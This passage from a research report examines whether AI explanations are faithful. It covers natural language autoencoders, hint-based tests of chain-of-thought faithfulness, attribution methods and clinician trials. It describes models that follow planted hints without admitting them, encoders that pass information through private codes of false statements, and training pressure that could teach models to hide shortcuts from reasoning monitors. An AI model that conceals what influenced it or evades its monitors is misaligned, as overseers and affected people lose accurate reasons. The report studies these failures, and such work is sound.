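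False details can even help reconstruction. Another independent researcher trained an NLA for a larger Qwen model, and about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the passage. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. A name such as "Bing Maps" signals to the reconstructor that the passage is about maps and software, even if the passage never mentions Bing. When the researcher added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the passage, the share that did rose from 12 to 42 percent, and the FVE stayed at about 0.42. This suggests that explanations can be made more accurate with little loss in reconstruction, but that accuracy needs a separate reward.

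Changing a single claim in an explanation usually has little effect on the reconstructor's output. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released Qwen NLA. Reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of them. Dingeto calls this figure a lower bound because the test misses some claims that the reconstructor uses.

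Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test that compared explanations. The reconstructor turned each explanation into an activation, and the test checked which was closest to the original. An activation's own explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer reconstruction than copies of itself with one altered claim only 60 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. With just 35 conversations, the 60 percent result could be due to chance.

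Denamganaï assumes that the unaltered explanation is true. This is a strong assumption, because Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported. Some of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which can't show whether true claims produce better reconstructions. The experiment still shows that a single claim has little effect on the score. Changing one claim added 0.06 degrees on average to the angle between the rebuilt activation and the original, while using another activation's explanation added about 24 degrees.

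### Identifying an activation and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in five steps that this weakness is built into the method.

1. Training rewards a text for how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. The reconstructor can rebuild the activation if the text identifies which activation it was.
3. A text can identify an activation without truly describing what the activation does in the model.
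4. A false description can therefore score as well as a true one, provided the reconstructor turns both into nearly the same activation.
5. A high FVE therefore does not show that the descriptions are true.

Suppose the bank's NLA produces the explanation, "The application mentions missed payments, and the model is refusing her because of them." The first half identifies the activation, since it distinguishes this application from most others. The second half describes what the activation does. If the model has processed the missed payments but is refusing her because of her postcode, the second half is false. The reconstructor may still rebuild the activation well from the first half.

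The third step is easier to assess in an extreme case where the bank's activations record only whether an applicant has heavy debts and whether she has missed payments. There are then four possible activations, and the verbalizer and reconstructor come to use a private code.

| What the activation records | What the verbalizer writes |
|---|---|
| Heavy debts only | "She owns a red bicycle." |
| Missed payments only | "She owns a blue bicycle." |
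| Both | "She owns a green bicycle." |
| Neither | "She owns no bicycle." |

The reconstructor can rebuild all four activations exactly, so the FVE is 1. But the applications don't mention bicycles, and the regulator learns nothing about anyone's refusal. The third step is therefore correct in principle, and an explanation can get a perfect score without explaining anything.

Such codes can develop without anyone planning them. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial texts with exactly known contents, and in all five runs of standard training the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. To confirm that these statements served as a private code, Dingeto gave the same explanations to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The true statements still affected its output, but the false ones mostly did not.

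### Readable text, interventions and other checks

One reply is that real NLAs have safeguards against codes. The warm start and the penalty keep the text close to ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and none of these changes reduced the FVE much. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations, and the typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation only 2 percent of the way towards the activation rebuilt from another explanation.

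This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against a code made of false statements, because a French translation would still mention a red bicycle. The penalty wouldn't prevent the second kind of code either, since "She owns a red bicycle" is good English. Dingeto's second reconstructor is a better test for it.

Another reply, supported by the rhyme and reward experiments, is that editing an explanation can change what the model does. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link, but argue that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score, and that the link does not establish what the activation represents. For example, changing "reward" to "penalty" might have altered the model's belief about its reward or acted like a new instruction.

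They nevertheless recommend the same procedure as a check on individual claims. If the NLA attributed a refusal to a short credit history, the bank's engineers could change "short" to "long" and run both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. If the two activations were almost identical, the FVE would not support that claim. If they differed, the engineers could steer the model with the difference and see whether the refusal score fell. They would still need to test the model on unusual applicants, because the reconstructor might have learned to associate a long credit history with age.

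In reply, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely most on corroboration by other methods. Šekrst and Geld agree that this works where other methods exist, as with the faulty training data, but think it fails where people most want an NLA. Anthropic reports that on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, explanations indicated that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making test questions more realistic tended to lower the figure, as expected. But activations that responded to artificial-looking text would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

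The bank can check explanations more easily than someone searching for a hidden belief, because it can compare each claim about an applicant with her file, and it can change her application and run the model again. Šekrst and Geld also recommend that the bank report claims about the applicant separately from claims about the model's reasons, mark every untested description as a hypothesis, and publish the error rate for the claims it can check. They argue that the error rate for claims about the model's reasons should be assumed to be at least as high, since those claims are harder to check.

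Their argument establishes that the FVE doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and the experiment with false warm starts shows that this problem arises in practice. The argument doesn't show that any particular explanation is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also treat explanations as hypotheses, so the disagreement is mostly about how much weight other people will give to a fluent explanation reported with its FVE.

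### Models that answer questions about activations

A bank that already has a list of reasons might prefer to ask about them directly. Anthropic has trained models called activation oracles, which answer ordinary-language questions about an activation they are given. In one test, another model gave hints about a secret word it had been trained never to say, and the oracle had to find the word from that model's activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to compare activations from such models with those of the original models, and recovered the secret word for most of the trained models.

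Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, whereas an NLA can train on any text. An oracle's answers also depend on how people word the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed the scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction. The oracles' answers also included made-up reasons, which the researchers found harder to detect than an NLA's because the question had already suggested them. If a credit officer asked whether the applicant was refused for missed payments, an oracle could produce a plausible "yes" that was not based on the activation.

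It is also unclear what the usual tests of these tools measure. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a method could do well on popular benchmarks without access to the internals of the model it was describing. The bank should therefore ask the same question of a model that sees only the application. If that model gives the same answer, the oracle may have worked out a sensible reason from the applicant's details, as a credit officer would.

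### Legal, clinical and financial concepts

None of these studies tested NLAs or activation oracles against a profession's own list of concepts, with lawyers, clinicians or credit officers as judges. The nearest evidence is Denamganaï's altered explanations, based on ordinary conversations with a chatbot. One replaced "trademark" with "copyright", and another replaced "hypertension" (high blood pressure) with "hypercholesterolemia" (high cholesterol). A lawyer or doctor would consider these serious mistakes, but the reconstructor barely distinguished such explanations from the originals.

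The 26 trade-secret factors would make a suitable test because Zhang and Ashley already have labelled passages for each one. Researchers could run an NLA on passages about a product that the defendant reverse-engineered and passages about a product that someone only could have reverse-engineered. Lawyers would see only the explanations and say which of the two factors applied to each passage. If they were right about half the time, the NLA's explanations would include the theme of reverse engineering but not the distinction that matters in court, regardless of its FVE.

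Dingeto suggests changing the model rather than the tool that reads it. During training, small added components predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. In a small language model trained this way, an independent probe separated an NLA's true claims about the chosen facts from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The facts concerned only whether certain words were present, which is much simpler than a legal factor or a reason for refusing credit. A bank could try this with its own list of reasons, but it would have to retrain its model and would still need interventions to find out which of them the model used.

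## Explanations that convince readers without being faithful

A credit officer who reads the explanation "debts too high for her income" can judge whether that is a good reason to refuse a loan, but can't tell from the explanation whether the network based its decision on it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this as the difference between plausibility and faithfulness.

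One example is a model with an extra component that writes explanations. Developers train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns to produce the kind of reasons people give. Nothing in the training connects its sentences to what the rest of the model computes. If a bank trained such a component on old refusal letters, the component would write convincing letters even for applicants the model had refused because of their postcode.

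Expert approval measures plausibility because experts know about loans or patients, not about the network. A loan officer who approves an explanation confirms that a competent officer might have given the same reason, but would have approved it even if the network had reached its decision in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. An implausible explanation at least makes people ask questions. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argues that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, which makes pursuing it an ethical issue.

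Plausibility may still be some evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that language models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. The sample was small, and plausibility was judged by GPT-4o rather than by people. The result might help a bank choose between two models, but it doesn't show which of two explanations of the same refusal is faithful.

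### Planted hints

Language models can explain their own answers, usually fluently. To test whether these explanations are faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, so they introduce an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

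In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that adds hints toward wrong answers to a model's prompt and checks whether its explanation mentions them. Models followed the hints and wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the hints. In January 2025, Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When the hint was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59 percent of the cases where it had switched to the suggested answer, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary model built on the same base. The rate depended heavily on the hint. When the hint was a black square next to one of the options, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 25 percent of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", every model's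 rate was close to zero.

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 percent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these answers. Model size made little difference. Young scored the reasoning in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the cases where it found none.

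| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Unauthorized access revealed this answer" | 79.4% | 88.4% |
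| Overall | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The large gap for the professor is probably because the program counted any phrase such as "the professor said" as an acknowledgement. A model can mention the professor and still present its answer as the result of its own analysis. The rates also can't be used to measure progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's, but Young's test used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed.

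Another of Young's results is more worrying for anyone who sees only the final answer. Reasoning models write their working first and then a separate answer for the user. A simple keyword search found the hint in the working in about 87.5 percent of cases, but in the answer in only 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that a hint almost never appears in the answer without also appearing in the working. If a bank based its refusal letters on such a model's final answers, the letters could omit influences mentioned in the working.

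### Stated reasons and actual influences

A planted hint tests for one influence chosen in advance, whereas *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests all the concepts in a question. For each concept, another language model rewrites the question without it, and the researchers measure how far the distribution of answers shifts over 50 runs. They also count how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and negative if they tend to cite the concepts that matter least.

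The researchers used 30 questions from medical licensing exams, each describing a patient. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30. The margins of error are wide, and Claude's true score could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.59. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

In one question, the model has to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low. She is alert, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The table shows three of the concepts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

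| Concept | Effect on the answer when removed | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor would probably accept low vital signs and refusal of treatment as relevant, so the explanations are plausible, but they never included the concept with the largest effect. The method is imperfect because the model that rewrites the questions sometimes makes mistakes, and removing one concept may have little effect if a related one conveys the same information.

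Matton and colleagues also found explanations that left out the effect of safety training. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model has to choose which of them is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The references to wealth had therefore contributed to its refusals, but none of its explanations mentioned them.

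These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) extracts the concepts that an explanation cites, checks each one against the model's activations, and scores the explanation by the share that pass. In one task, the model has to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, and the explanation should cite Ingmar Bergman. The explanation counts as faithful if a tool that describes activations in words finds the cited director in the model's early processing of the question. For Gemma-2-27B, 68.8 percent of explanations of correct answers passed. Passing shows only that the model represented the cited person, not that it used that information.

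A second task is closer to professional work and uses a stronger test. Models sorted legal clauses into types and explained their choices. The researchers then removed each cited concept from the activations to see whether the model's confidence in its answer changed. For correct answers, Mistral-7B's explanations scored 94.8 percent and Gemma-2-27B's scored 53.0 percent. However, the score does not penalise omissions, so a letter that gave one true reason for a refusal and left out three others would score 100 percent.

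Matton and colleagues' measure penalises omissions but doesn't examine the model's internals. NeuroFaith does examine them, but it doesn't account for omissions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such tests, describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, because the measures depend on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

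### When attribution methods disagree

Many explanations come from outside the model. Attribution methods, for example, are programs that calculate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. They may seem more objective because they don't produce fluent stories, but they can give different reasons for the same decision.

Suppose the bank's network rates an applicant from 0 to 1 on three factors and calculates her refusal score as

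6 × (the larger of heavy debts and missed payments) + 2 × short credit history − 3

She has 0.9 for heavy debts and 1 for each of the others, so her score is 5. Three common kinds of attribution give these results.

| Method | Heavy debts | Missed payments | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one factor to zero and measure the drop in the score | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Measure how steeply the score rises with each factor | 0 | 6 | 2 |
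| Average each factor's contribution over every order of adding them (Shapley values) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2 |

Three methods of explaining a bank's score for an applicant give different rankings of the factors behind it. The first measures how the score would change if a single factor were removed, and it ranks her short credit history highest. The second measures the effect of a slight change in each factor, and the third divides the whole score among the factors. Both rank her missed payments highest, but only the third gives her debts any weight. All the arithmetic is correct, so the bank could defend any of these rankings, and an applicant who saw only one would not know that the others existed.

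*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) confirmed that leading explanation methods often disagree across several kinds of model and real-world data. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 percent had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving them. A developer can also hide a model's bias from some attribution methods by building the model to recognise the artificial inputs these methods use and give unbiased outputs for them.

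### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation could still protect people if it helped them notice when a model was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

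| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps showed evidence of the bias, but they reduced the harm from the biased model by only about 2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician who asked what bone density had to do with pneumonia could have rejected the prediction. The study therefore suggests that even an explanation that reveals a fault may not help if readers don't recognise the fault.

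Smaller studies are consistent with these findings. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and clarity. Those ratings measure plausibility, and the survey could not show whether the heatmaps improved decisions.

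*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a more encouraging result, but the researchers tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will also make them more accurate. A study has to include wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues' did, to tell good judgement from obedience.

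There seem to be no comparable trials with judges, loan officers or auditors. Assuming that they do better than clinicians would be risky, because the clinicians were diagnosing a familiar condition and had the patient's history and test results.

### Choosing the explanation that experts like

Approval is even weaker evidence when someone has used it to choose the explanation. Several explanations often fit the same model equally well, as Méloux and colleagues showed for small networks, and using different attribution methods or wordings produces more. Suppose the bank's engineers have ten explanations of its refusals that all pass their technical tests, but only two are faithful. Credit officers approve 30 percent of such explanations, whether or not they are faithful. If the engineers show the officers one explanation at random, it has a 30 percent chance of approval. If they show all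 ten and keep one that the officers like, the chance of ending up with an approved explanation rises to 97 percent, but the chance that it is faithful is still 20 percent.

This argument is weak because it assumes that officers' taste is unrelated to faithfulness. A good credit model mostly uses good reasons, so officers who prefer good reasons will often be right. But they will be wrong when the model uses bad reasons, and those cases matter most. Suppose the model refuses 90 applicants because of their debts and 10 because of their postcode, and the officers always prefer the explanation based on debts. They will choose correctly for the 90 and incorrectly for the 10 whom the model treated unfairly.

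Training can make the same kind of selection automatically. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that grades answers roughly as people would. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the grader and gave it pairs of answers in which a model had followed a hint but admitted it in only one. GPT-4o strongly preferred the answers without the admission. A grader that isn't told the hint changed the answer can mistake an admission for confusion. This is indirect evidence that such training makes explanations less faithful, because GPT-4o stood in for the graders that companies use.

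Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning could have a similar effect, because the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor this reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for detecting misbehaviour, according to a company safety report that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

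Developers can also train models to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt has influenced them, as Siegel and Turpin describe in an article for the company Scale AI. Before this training, models that had learned to exploit such hints mostly hid that they were using them. Afterwards they almost always admitted it, including for hints that the training had not covered. This is promising, but a model trained this way might also report being influenced by hints that had no effect, so researchers would still need to test whether its admissions are true.

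### Tests that an explanation can fail

The bank can limit the effect of selection by having its engineers write down what the explanation implies before they run any test. For instance, they might write that removing missed payments will lower the refusal score by at least 2 points for a certain group of applicants, while removing income will change it by less than 0.5. They could not then adjust the explanation to fit the results. They would also have to report how many explanations they tried. If a false explanation has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent false ones passes is about 40 percent. A second test on new applicants would eliminate most of the lucky ones.

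An explanation also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Her overall financial profile" doesn't predict how any particular change to an application would affect the decision, so no result could count against it. Matton and colleagues, by contrast, describe explanations that could be tested and that failed. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. Those explanations implied that the same candidate would still be chosen if the two swapped genders. After the swap, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time.

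A true explanation can also fail a badly designed test. For instance, if either of two reasons is enough for a refusal and the engineers remove only one, the refusal remains. The engineers have to account for such combinations when they write their predictions.

Decoys test whether readers can tell real explanations from false ones, not whether a given explanation is faithful. The bank would mix decoys with real explanations and see whether credit officers could tell them apart. Each decoy must cite a fact that is true of the applicant, or officers could reject it by checking her file. For example, a decoy could cite her low income if her income is in fact low but interventions have shown that the network ignored it.

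Suppose half of the explanations are decoys, and officers approve 85 percent of the real ones and 80 percent of the decoys. An approved explanation then has a 52 percent chance of being real, up from 50 percent before review. If they approved only 20 percent of the decoys, the chance would be 81 percent. The officers would probably do badly at distinguishing real explanations from decoys, since they can't tell from a plausible sentence what the network did. Showing this would still be useful, because the bank could no longer offer their approval as evidence of faithfulness. Decoys can't replace interventions, because the engineers need interventions to establish which explanations are false.

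### Using an unfaithful explanation to check the answer

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone judge whether an answer is right. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and a doctor can check software's recommendation of a blood thinner against the guideline it cites. In AI safety research, Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can be very informative for monitoring a model even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

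This defence works when the reader can verify the reasons independently and those reasons are enough to settle the answer. A proof meets both conditions, but a diagnosis often fails the second, because a list of true symptoms may fit several diseases. An explanation that mentions only the symptoms that fit one disease can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the X-rays and test results they needed to check the biased models' predictions, but their accuracy still fell.

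The defence also doesn't help when the reader needs the model's actual reason, as a refused applicant does under Regulation B. Suppose the network refused her because of her postcode, but the letter gives her debts as the reason. A loan officer could check her debts, find them too high and conclude that the refusal was justified, and nobody would learn that it was based on her postcode.
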